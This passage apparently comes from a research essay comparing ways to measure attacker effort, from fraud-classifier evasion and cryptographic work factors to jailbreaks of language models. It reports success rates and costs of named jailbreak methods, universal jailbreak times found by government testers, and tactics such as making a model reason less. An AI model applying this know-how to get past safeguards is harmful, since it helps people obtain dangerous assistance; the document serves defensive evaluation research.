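Kireev and colleagues also include the attacker's gain g, which makes the attacker's profit g − c(x, x′). An attacker who wants a profit of at least τ will spend up to g − τ. This budget is larger for a $2,000 fraud than for a $200 one, whereas the usual δ is the same for every input.

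They tested this on about 600,000 card transactions, some of them fraudulent. Based on prices in darknet markets, they assumed that an attacker could change the type of device for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the type of payment card for $20. Averaged over three kinds of classifier, attacks succeeded 45 percent of the time with a budget of $10 and 57 percent with $30. An attacker with $10 can't afford to change the card type, so most of the successes needed no more than 30 cents' worth of changes. The reported rate with no limit on spending was 68 percent, which is odd because a $30 budget already covers all three changes, and broader searches without a limit succeeded only about 56 percent of the time.

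Training on attacks within an assumed budget protected the classifiers against attackers who spent no more than that. But when the assumed budget was $30, accuracy fell so far that ignoring the three entries would have been better. Ignoring them reduces accuracy from 75.5 to 68.5 percent and leaves this attacker with nothing useful to change. The defender also has to know the attacker's prices, or at least a lower bound on them.

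These experiments put a price on changes but not on the search for them. The search takes thousands of runs of the classifier but may finish in seconds, which costs almost nothing compared with a $20 card. If each operation costs p, the two axes combine into one total:

total cost = c(x, x′) + p × T.

The attacker chooses the combination of changes and search that takes the least total work. Typing different words into a chatbot takes no extra work, so the total is just the work of searching.

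Suppose a fraudster can disguise a payment in two ways. One uses a new device and email domain, and takes 800 trials to find a combination that works. The other adds a new card, which looks less suspicious, and takes only 40 trials. The trial counts are invented, but the prices of the changes come from Kireev and colleagues.

| Disguise | Changes | Trials | Total at $0.05 a trial | Total at $0.01 a trial |
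|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device and email | $0.30 | 800 | $40.30 | $8.30 |
| Device, email and card | $20.30 | 40 | $22.30 | $20.70 |

At 5 cents a trial, the cheapest attack includes buying the card and costs $22.30, so a $15 fraud isn't worth attempting. At 1 cent a trial, the cheapest attack is to search for longer without a new card. It costs $8.30, so the same fraud makes a profit. A $10 limit on changes would have excluded the cheapest attack in the first case, because it rules out the new card.

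Which disguise is cheaper also depends on the number of frauds. If a disguise keeps working once found, the fraudster pays for the trials only once but for the changes every time. At 5 cents a trial, 100 frauds cost $40 + 100 × $0.30 = $70 without new cards and $2 + 100 × $20.30 = $2,032 with them. The disguise without new cards, which was more expensive for one fraud, is now cheaper by a factor of 29.

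## Which of the attacker's operations should be counted?

NIST gives two figures for the strength of the cipher AES-128. NIST's key-management tables list 128 bits, because a brute-force search takes about 2^128 trials. *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, NIST's rules for choosing algorithms that resist quantum computers, puts the same search at about 2^143 logic gates. A gate performs one basic operation, such as combining two bits into one. Testing a key takes about 2^15 (33,000) gates, so counting gates instead of trials raises the figure for the same attack by 15 bits.

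NIST needed to count gates because attacks on its new algorithms consist of quite different steps from trying AES keys. But counting gates requires specifying many details. *CryptAttackTester* (2023) presents a program that requires analysts to define every step of an attack and the model of computation, and then tests their predictions on small cases. The paper puts the median number of bit operations in a brute-force search for an AES-128 key at just under 2^141.89. Most of the gap between this figure and NIST's arises because the median search covers only half the keys.

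### Memory, parallelism and depth

A gate count leaves out data movement. *Sieving with Streamed Memory Access* (Zhao, Ding and Yang, 2025) reports that adding two 32-bit numbers takes 0.9 picojoules, while fetching 32 bits from main memory takes 640, about 700 times as much. The omission hardly matters for a brute-force key search, which needs almost no memory, but it matters a great deal for some other attacks.

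Kyber, a scheme for agreeing on secret keys that NIST has since standardised, is an example. The best known attacks on it search an enormous list of vectors for pairs that combine into shorter ones. An April 2022 analysis estimated that breaking the smallest version, Kyber-512, takes 2^137 bit operations. This is 6 bits below the 2^143 that NIST's Category 1 requires, but it excludes the work of fetching the vectors from memory. Moody (2022), in *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms*, announced that NIST planned to keep Kyber-512. Ray Perlner, also of NIST, explained in the same discussion that estimates from the designers of two rival schemes implied that memory access would add 20 to 40 bits, and Kyber-512 needed only 6 to reach Category 1.

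Bernstein (2023), in *Kyber security level?*, called the 40 bits a miscalculation. Bernstein estimated that an older version of the attack needed about 2^151 bit operations for computation and the equivalent of 2^154 for memory access, a difference of about 3 bits rather than 40. Perlner replied that the two figures weren't comparable because the second left out several factors that the first included.

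According to the slides by Zhao and colleagues, NIST later estimated that the attack takes 2^147 gates if memory is ignored and the equivalent of 2^160 if it is counted. Zhao and colleagues think attackers can avoid most of the difference. Their version of the attack sorts the vectors into successively smaller groups that fit into successively faster memory, though they leave open how well this would work on custom chips. Jaques (2024), in *Memory adds no cost to lattice sieving*, also found that rearranging the attack avoids the overhead of memory asymptotically, at least for a computer built in three dimensions. For Kyber's parameters, however, Jaques estimated that memory adds 7 to 23 bits.

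Dividing an attack among many processors can also change how many operations it takes. In a reply to Bernstein's *Structure of memory access in sieving* (2023), John Schanck estimated the operations needed for memory access in one part of an attack on Kyber-512. One processor with all the memory would need 2^133 operations and would never finish. Dividing the work would raise the total to 2^142 operations for 2^37 processors and 2^159 for 2^97 processors.

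Cryptographers therefore also look at depth, the number of operations that must run one after another. Grover's algorithm, a search method for quantum computers, finds one key among N in about √N steps, but each step depends on the one before. If an attacker divides the keys among S machines, each needs √(N/S) steps, and together they do S × √(N/S) = √(N × S). A hundred machines finish ten times sooner but do ten times as much work in total. They would finish a hundred times sooner with ordinary brute force, and do no extra work.

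NIST estimates that a quantum attack on AES-128 takes 2^170/D gates, where D is the greatest circuit depth the attacker can run. The attack takes 2^130 gates if D is 2^40, roughly the depth that currently planned quantum computers could reach in a year, and 2^106 gates if D is 2^64.

Attacks on models differ in the same way. An attacker can send a thousand unrelated prompts at once, but each step of a gradient search starts from the result of the previous step. Similarly, when an attacker uses the target's replies to choose new prompts, each prompt depends on the results of earlier ones.

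### What an attacker on a model spends

Someone attacking a classifier or language model can use at least seven kinds of resources. Which one runs out first depends mainly on the attacker's access.

| Resource | Possible unit | When it is likely to be scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes through the target | Passes or FLOPs | The attacker has the weights and runs the model |
| Queries to the target | Calls or tokens | The developer hosts the model and limits its use |
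| Computation on a helper model | FLOPs or calls | The attacker can seldom query the target, and prepares attacks on a substitute or has another model write them |
| Skilled time | Hours | No automatic attack works on a hosted model, so people have to invent one |
| Money | Dollars | The attacker pays for every query to a hosted model, or has to buy something such as a payment card |
| Accounts lost to detection | Banned accounts | The developer monitors a hosted model and makes new accounts hard to get |
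| Tools built beforehand | Any of the above, spent once | The attacker has little access to the target and only a few uses for the tool |

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, and a backward pass calculates the gradient. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

Attackers can often use less of one resource by using more of another. Someone who can send a hosted classifier only ten queries may first train a hundred substitute networks, and someone with no computing power may copy a jailbreak from a website. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) counts FLOPs and observes that using a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would require none. It argues that such prompts are of limited value because developers will probably patch them. That may be true of old prompts, but an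 attacker needs only one that still works.

### One attack in five units

A rough calculation, which is illustrative and not a published measurement, shows how much the unit matters. Suppose an attacker runs a 100-step gradient search on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. One forward pass on a standard-size image takes about 4.1 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition, or 8.2 × 10^9 FLOPs. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts a backward pass as about two forward passes. By that rule, each step takes about 2.5 × 10^10 FLOPs, and the whole attack takes about 2.5 × 10^12.

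| Unit | Amount | Base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 100 | 6.6 |
| Forward passes, or the equivalent | 300 | 8.2 |
| FLOPs | 2.5 × 10^12 | 41 |
| Bit operations, at 2^14 per FLOP | 4 × 10^16 | 55 |
| Seconds, at 10^13 FLOPs a second | 0.25 | −2 |

The rate of 2^14 bit operations, from Bernstein's reply to Perlner (2020) in *Update on category 1 security*, is for multiplying two 64-bit numbers. Neural networks usually use shorter numbers, so the true figure is lower. A modern graphics processor can do well over 10^13 FLOPs a second, but it is less efficient when processing one picture at a time, so the attack might take a second or two in practice.

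Even the FLOP count depends on conventions. Some people count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, which lowers the work factor by one bit. An attacker can also skip calculating the weight gradients in the backward pass, which lowers it by another 0.6 bits.

So 41 bits is meaningless without a unit. An attack that takes 41 bits of FLOPs finishes almost immediately, while 41 bits of queries to a hosted chatbot would be more than two trillion queries. Differences between two figures in the same unit are more useful. Doubling the number of steps adds one bit in every row of the table, as long as the work per step stays the same. But if the defender switches to a network that takes ten times as much computation to run, the FLOP count rises by 3.3 bits, even if the attack still takes 100 steps.

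### The case for FLOPs

In 2026 researchers disagreed about which unit to use for jailbreaks. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compares four kinds of attack by the FLOPs they use. Ehghaghi and colleagues also count FLOPs, and explicitly present them as a way to give language models a work factor.

Proponents of counting FLOPs give three reasons. The number of FLOPs doesn't depend on the hardware, whereas the time an attack takes can vary by orders of magnitude with the processor and how the attacker batches the work. FLOPs also measure gradient steps, calls to a helper model and calls to the target on one scale. Anyone who knows the hardware or the contract can convert FLOPs into energy, hours or dollars.

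To estimate the FLOPs in a forward pass, Ehghaghi and colleagues use the standard approximation

FLOPs = 2 × N × L,

where N is the number of parameters in the model and L is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it processes. They add up the passes through the target, any helper model that writes prompts, and the judge that decides whether the attack has worked.

Counting FLOPs reveals differences that a count of attempts would miss. Suppose the target and the judge each have 8 billion parameters. The target writes 250 tokens, the judge reads 2,000, and the gradient attack works on a prompt of 100, all close to the averages in the experiments. Trying one ready-made template then takes about 3.6 × 10^13 FLOPs. One step of the gradient attack, which tests 128 changes to the prompt before asking for a reply, takes about 2.5 × 10^14, or seven times as much, although both get one reply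 from the target.

The ratio depends heavily on which operations the evaluator counts. The judge model accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the template's FLOPs. An attacker who reads the replies personally doesn't need a judge model, and without it the gradient step takes 53 times as many FLOPs as the template. Ehghaghi and colleagues also acknowledge that FLOPs may not reflect memory bandwidth, delays and how well an attack runs in parallel. Leaving out much the same factors caused the dispute over Kyber.

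### The case for counting calls

He, Wen and colleagues (2026) replied in *Fair ASR* in August that a single total in FLOPs combines resources with quite different limits. They prefer to count calls to the target. Every attack that works through a model's inputs and outputs must call the target, but not every attack uses a helper model or gradients. Developers limit calls with quotas and may suspend an account that keeps sending harmful requests. Anyone can count calls, while the FLOPs a closed model uses are generally secret.

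He and colleagues tested 11 attacks on five models, allowing up to 100 calls for each harmful request and stopping at the first success. Refusals, blocked replies and practice runs counted as calls. They recorded calls to the attacker's helper model separately and left out calls to the judge. For five of the attacks, the table gives the percentage of 100 requests on which each attack succeeded, averaged over the models.

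| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4 | 83.8 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| TAP | 16.4 | 36.4 | 59.6 | 71.6 |
| Best-of-N | 9.2 | 27.2 | 59.6 | 78.6 |
| PAIR | 0.8 | 29.8 | 43.0 | 54.4 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2 | 24.4 | 55.0 | 77.2 |

Best-of-N makes random changes to the request, and the other four use a helper model to write prompts. TAP is ahead of Best-of-N at five calls, level at 30 and behind at 100, so a comparison at a single limit could favour either. CodeAttack, a set of eight handwritten templates, succeeded on 91.2 percent of requests within eight calls without a helper model.

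He and colleagues then combined some of the methods that required less work into a new attack. With a limit of 20 calls, it succeeded on 85 percent of requests to GPT-5, using 7.19 calls per request on average. That is about 8.5 calls per success, or 3.1 bits.

Counting calls leaves out tokens, prices and the work of writing templates by hand, as He and colleagues concede, so the effort of writing CodeAttack's templates is not counted. An attacker who spends a month searching for a jailbreak on a copy of an open model and then uses it once on a hosted model is counted as making one call. How much a call to a helper model contributes also depends on the model. Replacing PAIR's helper with another model of about the same size raised its average success rate from 54.4 to 62.6 percent.

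The attacker's access should settle most of this disagreement. With published weights, nobody can limit or even see the attacker's calls, so computation is the natural thing to count. With a hosted model, the developer does the target's computation, and the attacker notices it only in the price and the waiting time, so a FLOP total counts the developer's work as the attacker's. Bellare and colleagues kept an attacker's running time and number of tagged messages separate for a similar reason.

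### Reporting several costs

An evaluator can use more than one unit. He and colleagues also compared attacks on Llama 3.1 8B by two measures of effort. Four of the attacks that reached a 60 percent success rate were Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other attack reached that rate with less effort by one measure without needing more by the other.

| Attack | Limit on calls to the target | Average calls to the helper |
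|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 |

A list like this can show what a defence achieves. Suppose a developer allows only ten attempts at any request. PAIR and Rainbow Teaming no longer reach 60 percent, and TAP needs the fewest helper calls of the remaining attacks. The attacker now needs 16.6 helper calls instead of 7.1, so the limit adds 1.2 bits to the work factor, counted in helper calls.

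Blocked calls should have their own column because they get accounts banned. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the new attack by He and colleagues made 1,580 calls and succeeded on 46 of 100 requests, and a content filter blocked 40.4 percent of the calls. A simpler version made 1,198 calls and succeeded on 57 requests, with 15.1 percent blocked. The simpler version needed 21 calls per success instead of 34, a difference of 0.7 bits. It had about 3 blocked calls per success instead of 14, a difference of 2.1 bits. If the developer bans accounts after a certain number of blocked calls, the second difference matters more.

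Cryptographers already count several resources, but they don't always combine them in the same way. NIST's published criteria require every attack to need at least as many resources as the AES search by every measure that NIST considers relevant in practice. Perlner was more flexible in a 2020 message, saying that an attack with fewer than 2^143 gates might be acceptable if it needed a depth above 2^75, more than 2^120 bits of random memory access or more than 2^100 bits of memory. Perlner based the two memory limits on what an attacker could buy for 2^64 dollars, the estimated price of 2^143 bit operations, and the depth limit on how many requests to memory about 10,000 km away could be made one after another in 500 years.

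The flexible rule suits hosted models better, because the lack of a single resource can make an attack impractical. If a jailbreak takes a million calls and the developer closes each account after a hundred calls, the attacker needs about 10,000 accounts, however little computation each call takes. Almost any chatbot would fail the strict rule, since somebody can usually find an attack that needs little of at least one resource.

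For a hosted chatbot, a useful list would include calls to the target, blocked calls, computation on other models, hours of skilled work, and dollars spent. It would separate the resources used to prepare the attack from those used for each further request. Each list would cover a single attack, since the lowest figure for each resource may come from a different attack. Anyone who needs a single number can put a price on each resource and add them up, provided they also publish the prices.

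## How much computation do attacks take, and does it grow when the defender spends more?

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that developers should try to make attacks take too much computation to be worthwhile, instead of trying to stop every one. They measured how much computation three kinds of jailbreak needed on ten open language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

The gradient attack adds a short string to the request and uses the model's gradients to improve the string at each step. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request after every refusal. The template attack disguises the request with one of eight ready-made templates, chosen at random each time. For each of 200 harmful requests, each attack ran for up to ten steps and stopped once it succeeded.

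### Risk against computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues count the FLOPs used by the target, the judge and, for PAIR, the helper model. For each step of the gradient attack, they also count the equivalent of 131 passes over the prompt, three of them to calculate the gradient.

They then calculate two quantities for each limit k on the number of steps:

- R(k), the share of requests that the attack breaks within k steps
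- C(k), the average FLOPs that the attacker spends per request within k steps, with no further spending on a request once it breaks

Plotting R(k) against C(k) shows how much risk an attacker can create with a given amount of computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise this curve with C@0.5, the value of C(k) at the smallest limit k for which R(k) is at least one half.

Suppose every step takes 10 TFLOPs (one TFLOP is 10^12 FLOPs) and there are four requests. One breaks at the first step, another at the third, and two never break. With a limit of three steps, the attacker uses 10 TFLOPs on the first request and 30 on each of the others, an average of 25. Half the requests have broken, so C@0.5 is 25 TFLOPs. The conventional T/ε is the computation per success, which is 50 TFLOPs. This is twice C@0.5, or one bit higher.

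The table gives C@0.5 in TFLOPs on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Where an attack broke fewer than half the requests in ten steps, the table gives the share it broke instead.

| Model | Gradient attack | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
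| Tulu 3, base model | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3, after example conversations | 31% broken | 42% broken | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3, final model | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% broken | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

The gradient attack took about 2^44 FLOPs on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 2^48.5 on the largest, a 20-fold increase. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) equates 10^30 FLOPs with about 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre graphics processors, or about 4 × 10^14 FLOPs a second per processor. At that rate, the attack takes only a twentieth of a second on the smallest model and about one second on the largest. Real runs are slower. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed 3 to 10 hours on one processor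 to attack all 200 requests, or one to three minutes each.

However, a model's work factor depends on the attack that takes the least computation, which was the template attack for every model in the table. The computation it took rose only 2.8-fold between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, from 42.9 to 44.4 bits. On a second set of requests, which partly overlaps with the first, computation rose 19.8-fold for the gradient attack and 2.7-fold for the template attack.

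These ratios partly reflect how Ehghaghi and colleagues count computation. The largest Qwen2.5 model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as much computation. That explains most of the increase for the gradient attack. The template attack seems to avoid this increase because the count includes a judge model, which has 8 billion parameters whatever the target and uses nearly all the FLOPs when the target is small. If attackers read the replies themselves instead of using a judge, the computation for the template attack would also rise about 15-fold or more, but from a much lower starting point.

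The absolute figures are rough too. The judge uses about 32 TFLOPs to read its average input once, which is more than the 8.2 or 20.0 TFLOPs that Ehghaghi and colleagues report for an entire attack on the smallest model. The lowest figures in the table may therefore be about two bits too low.

### Training that makes attacks cheaper

Training can change how much computation an attack takes even when the model's size stays constant. The developers of Tulu 3 trained a base model on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse replies, and finally with rewards for answers that a program can check. Training on the conversations raised the computation needed for the template attack from 9.2 to 52.4 TFLOPs, or by 2.5 bits, but the two later stages halved it and also made the other two attacks easier. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the pairs of replies contained few attacks and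 that the final rewards may have made appropriate refusals a lower priority.

Safety training can also help against some attacks while making a model more vulnerable to others. Extra safety training on Qwen3-4B added 0.5 bits against PAIR and 0.2 bits against templates, but the gradient attack's success rate rose from 36 to 67 percent of requests. The training had used attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like the strings a gradient attack produces. On the same model, the computation needed for the template attack varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment requiring the most and hacking the least.

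An attacker without access to a model's weights can prepare the gradient attack on another model. Strings prepared on the smallest Qwen2.5 model succeeded on 15 percent of requests to Qwen3-8B. The success rate soon levelled off, so more computation on the small model would probably not have helped much.

The ten-step limit on the gradient attack matters a great deal, because a model that resists ten steps may not be hard to break with more. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran the same attack for up to 128 steps. Ehghaghi and colleagues also didn't design attacks for particular defences. Doing so would probably have reduced the computation needed. All their models are far smaller than the leading chatbots.

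Their automated judge could make attacks appear to need less computation than they do. In one of their examples, PAIR started with a request about downloading pirated files without getting caught. After ten steps, the request had become one about how to share open-source software, and the judge counted the harmless answer as a success.

### What a security parameter does

AES-256 uses 14 rounds of scrambling where AES-128 uses ten, so encryption takes roughly 40 percent more work, while a brute-force search takes 2^128 times as much work as it does against AES-128. Key length is a security parameter because increasing it raises the work of an attack much faster than the work of encryption.

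To compare settings for a model, suppose that the attacker's work A grows as a power of the defender's work D:

A = c × D^s,

where c is a constant. Doubling D then adds s bits to the work factor. If s is 1, both sides' costs grow at the same rate, and adding 40 bits makes the defence about a trillion times as expensive. A cipher does better than any fixed s, because each added key bit doubles A while D hardly changes.

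*Escaping Alignment* (2026) presents a theoretical model of repeated sampling in which the height of the barriers an attacker can overcome grows only as the logarithm of the number of attempts. Raising every barrier by a fixed amount would therefore multiply the attempts needed by a fixed factor, so barrier height would behave like key length. But nobody knows how to raise a real model's barriers by a chosen amount.

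### Larger models

A larger model takes more FLOPs to attack, but also more to use. A 250-token reply takes about 0.25 TFLOPs on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 3.5 on the largest. The gradient attack therefore takes about as much computation as 80 replies on the smallest model and 110 on the largest, or 6.3 and 6.8 bits. (Without the judge's computation, the increase would be closer to one bit.) The 128 bits of AES-128 are already measured in a similar unit, because trying a key takes about as much work as using the cipher once.

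Howe and colleagues studied the effect of model size in more detail, mostly on language models turned into classifiers, for example to detect spam. Their main models, the Pythia family, had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. Among models not trained against attacks, larger ones were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the gradient attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20 percent of the time. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Larger Pythia models generally needed more attack steps, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed about the same number, so using a larger Qwen2.5 model mainly increased the computation per step.

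A model may be harder to attack when it is more capable than the attacker. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models and found that attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. But more capable models were also better attackers, so this protection shrinks whenever attackers get a better model, whereas the protection from a long cryptographic key doesn't depend on how good the attacker's own cipher is.

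### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks against itself. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 texts, added the results to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 texts from the pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from over 90 percent to under 20 percent, and further rounds reduced it to below 5 percent. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved.

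Adversarial training resembles a longer key in that the developer does the extra computation only once, and the finished model takes no more computation to use. The attacker has to do more computation for each new text.

Howe and colleagues compared the computation used for adversarial training with the computation the gradient attack needed to succeed on 2 percent of texts. When they plotted attack computation against training computation on logarithmic scales, the slope s was below 1 for every model size. Doubling the adversarial training therefore added less than one bit to the attack's work, and the attacker gained if both sides doubled their computation. If s were 0.5, for example, adding 20 bits of attack work would take 2^40 times as much adversarial training.

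A 2 percent success rate is also a much easier goal for the attacker than the 50 percent that Ehghaghi and colleagues use. Howe and colleagues fit the attack results with the formula

ρ / (1 − ρ) = b × κ^a,

where ρ is the success rate, κ is the attacker's computation, and a and b depend on the model and task. If a is 1, going from 2 to 50 percent takes 49 times as much computation, or 5.6 bits.

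The outlook for the defender is better if the model grows too. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to become equally robust, although each round took more computation. As models grew, defence took a smaller share of the computation used in the original training, while attacks took a larger share. They suggest that if the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could take more computation than defending it.

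In October 2026, Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, put a number on part of this trend by reanalysing their data under a plan registered in advance. For the spam task, the adversarial training needed to get the attack success rate down to 10 percent grew as

N^0.60,

where N is the number of parameters, with a 95 percent interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. On three other tasks the exponent was between 0.35 and 0.49. Doubling the size of the spam classifier therefore required only about 1.5 times as much adversarial training. Between the smallest and largest models in the analysis, with 7.6 million and 2.6 billion parameters, its share of the original training computation fell from about 0.3 to 0.03 percent.

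The attack in this test always had 128 steps, so its FLOPs grew in proportion to N. Doubling the computation for adversarial training went with about 3.2 times as much attack computation, or 1.7 bits. That increase also requires a model 3.2 times as large, which takes about 3.2 times as much computation to train and run. The value of s is about 1 when this computation is included, and well above 1 when only adversarial training is counted.

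The exponent of 0.60 may also be too low. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest in Canale's analysis only five, and the attacks got harder more slowly for the small models. Canale thinks this probably made the small models appear to need more computation to defend. The four smallest models had the same number of rounds, but their exponent could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too uncertain to settle the question.

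A longer key makes every brute-force search harder, whereas adversarial training mainly protects against attacks like the ones in training. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers to resist attack strings at the end of a text. Larger models also resisted strings placed nine-tenths of the way through, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. In Canale's analysis, the gradient attack always succeeded at least 15 percent of the time against models trained only on random strings, so no amount of training in the data reached the 10 percent target. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) also predicts that each increase in the defender's budget helps less than the one before.

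Research on image classifiers had already suggested that more training would have a limited effect. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues trained classifiers of different sizes on different amounts of data, attacking the pictures during training, and fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D is now the number of training pictures. The loss is a measure of error, and A, B, α, β and E are constants for a given quality of training data. However large N and D become, the loss never falls below E. The best classifier took more than 10^21 FLOPs to train and reached 73.71 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 3 points above the previous record. The formula predicts a ceiling of about 90 percent. Reaching human performance, which is also about 90 percent, would take roughly 10^30 FLOPs, or nearly a billion times as much training for about 16 more percentage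 points.

Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself, because some attacks change what a picture appears to show. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the 2,629 attacked pictures the best classifier got wrong were no longer valid examples of their original class. More training mostly increases the number of pictures that resist attack, rather than the work needed to attack each picture.

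### Longer reasoning

Many newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can make them reason for longer without retraining them. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini against attacks. In one experiment, they gave the models arithmetic problems and told them to ignore a marked section of the prompt, which the attacker could fill with any text, for instance to try to make the model answer 42. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate eventually approached zero as the model reasoned for longer.

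The gain was smaller against human attackers. Forty testers tried to get o1-preview to break OpenAI's content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, a gain of one bit. They needed about 16 at each of the three middle levels. These averages are uncertain because the testers collected only 20 successful prompts at each level.

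Zaremba and colleagues found little evidence that longer reasoning helped models resist an automated attacker requesting harmful information. The attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts, often by removing any sign of bad intent from the request. The resulting answer might not break the model's rules, in which case longer reasoning would find no violation.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested open models by cutting off their reasoning at a set length or making them continue until they reached it. The table shows the approximate effect of increasing reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The change in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two success rates, assuming independent attempts.

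| Model and attack | Success at 100 tokens | Success at 16,000 tokens | Change in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, instructions hidden in a document | 65% | 25% | +1.4 |
| QwQ-32B, extracting a secret from the prompt | 40% | 20% | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, harmful requests | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| R1-Qwen-14B, hidden instructions, judged on the reasoning alone | 10% | over 80% | below −3 |

The defender's reasoning grew 160-fold, or 7.3 bits, while the attacker's work grew by at most 1.4 bits, so s is at most about 0.2. Every query requires the longer reasoning, but it may also give users better answers, which a longer cryptographic key doesn't do.

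When attackers can read the reasoning, as in the last row, longer reasoning can help them, because each extra token is another chance for the model to reveal something harmful.

The benefit of extra reasoning also varies between models. In *Safety Paradox* (2026), reasoning reduced the success rate of one attack on GPT-5 from 99.0 to 33.7 percent, while the rate for another model stayed above 93 percent at every setting. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, so it may work better alongside adversarial training than in place of it.

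Attackers can also try to make a model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this to o1-mini and left it more vulnerable, although o1-preview was much harder to affect. Internet encryption has had a similar problem with downgrade attacks, in which an attacker tricks two computers into using a short key. Developers can at least monitor for replies with unusually little reasoning.

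## What do expert hours and dollars say about current safeguards?

The measurements in FLOPs come from open models much smaller than the leading chatbots. People who test the leading chatbots have instead published how many hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak and how many dollars it takes to find one by automated search.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests developers' safeguards by trying to get past them as an attacker would. Its staff look for universal jailbreaks that produce answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

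The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system and more than seven hours on the second. That is about 40 times as long, or a little over 5 bits. The two jailbreaks had similar success rates, 98 and 89 percent.

However, the two times don't cover the same work. On the first system, the expert used a publicly known weakness, so somebody else had already done most of the preparation. On the second, the expert had to develop a new attack.

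The Institute made three similar comparisons among other recent systems.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case | Difference in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers' models, both for biological misuse | 30 minutes | at least 10 times as long | 3.3 or more |
| One model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 4.9 |
| A model with public weights and a well-defended hosted model | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 3.9 |

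The gap in the second comparison may arise because some safeguards, such as an extra model that monitors conversations, cover only one kind of misuse. Models with public weights are harder to defend because an attacker can switch off the monitoring and cheaply undo the refusal training, and the developer can't repair downloaded copies.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how often attacks succeeded. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies (2025) attributed the gains in safeguards to investment in engineering rather than to more intelligent models.

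By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested.

### Newer results for cyber misuse

In 2026 the Institute tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, developing a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks, took six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking how well the final version held up, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version.

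OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the next model in July, describes several rounds of testing in which the Institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to fix them. The Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, so the fixes between rounds evidently didn't make the next jailbreak very hard to find. The jailbreaks also didn't seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked on fixes for all the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the Institute expected to find similar ones with further testing.

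These testers had much better access than an ordinary attacker. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediately see how the filters classified each attempt. Someone without this information would probably need longer, but nobody has published a figure for how much longer.

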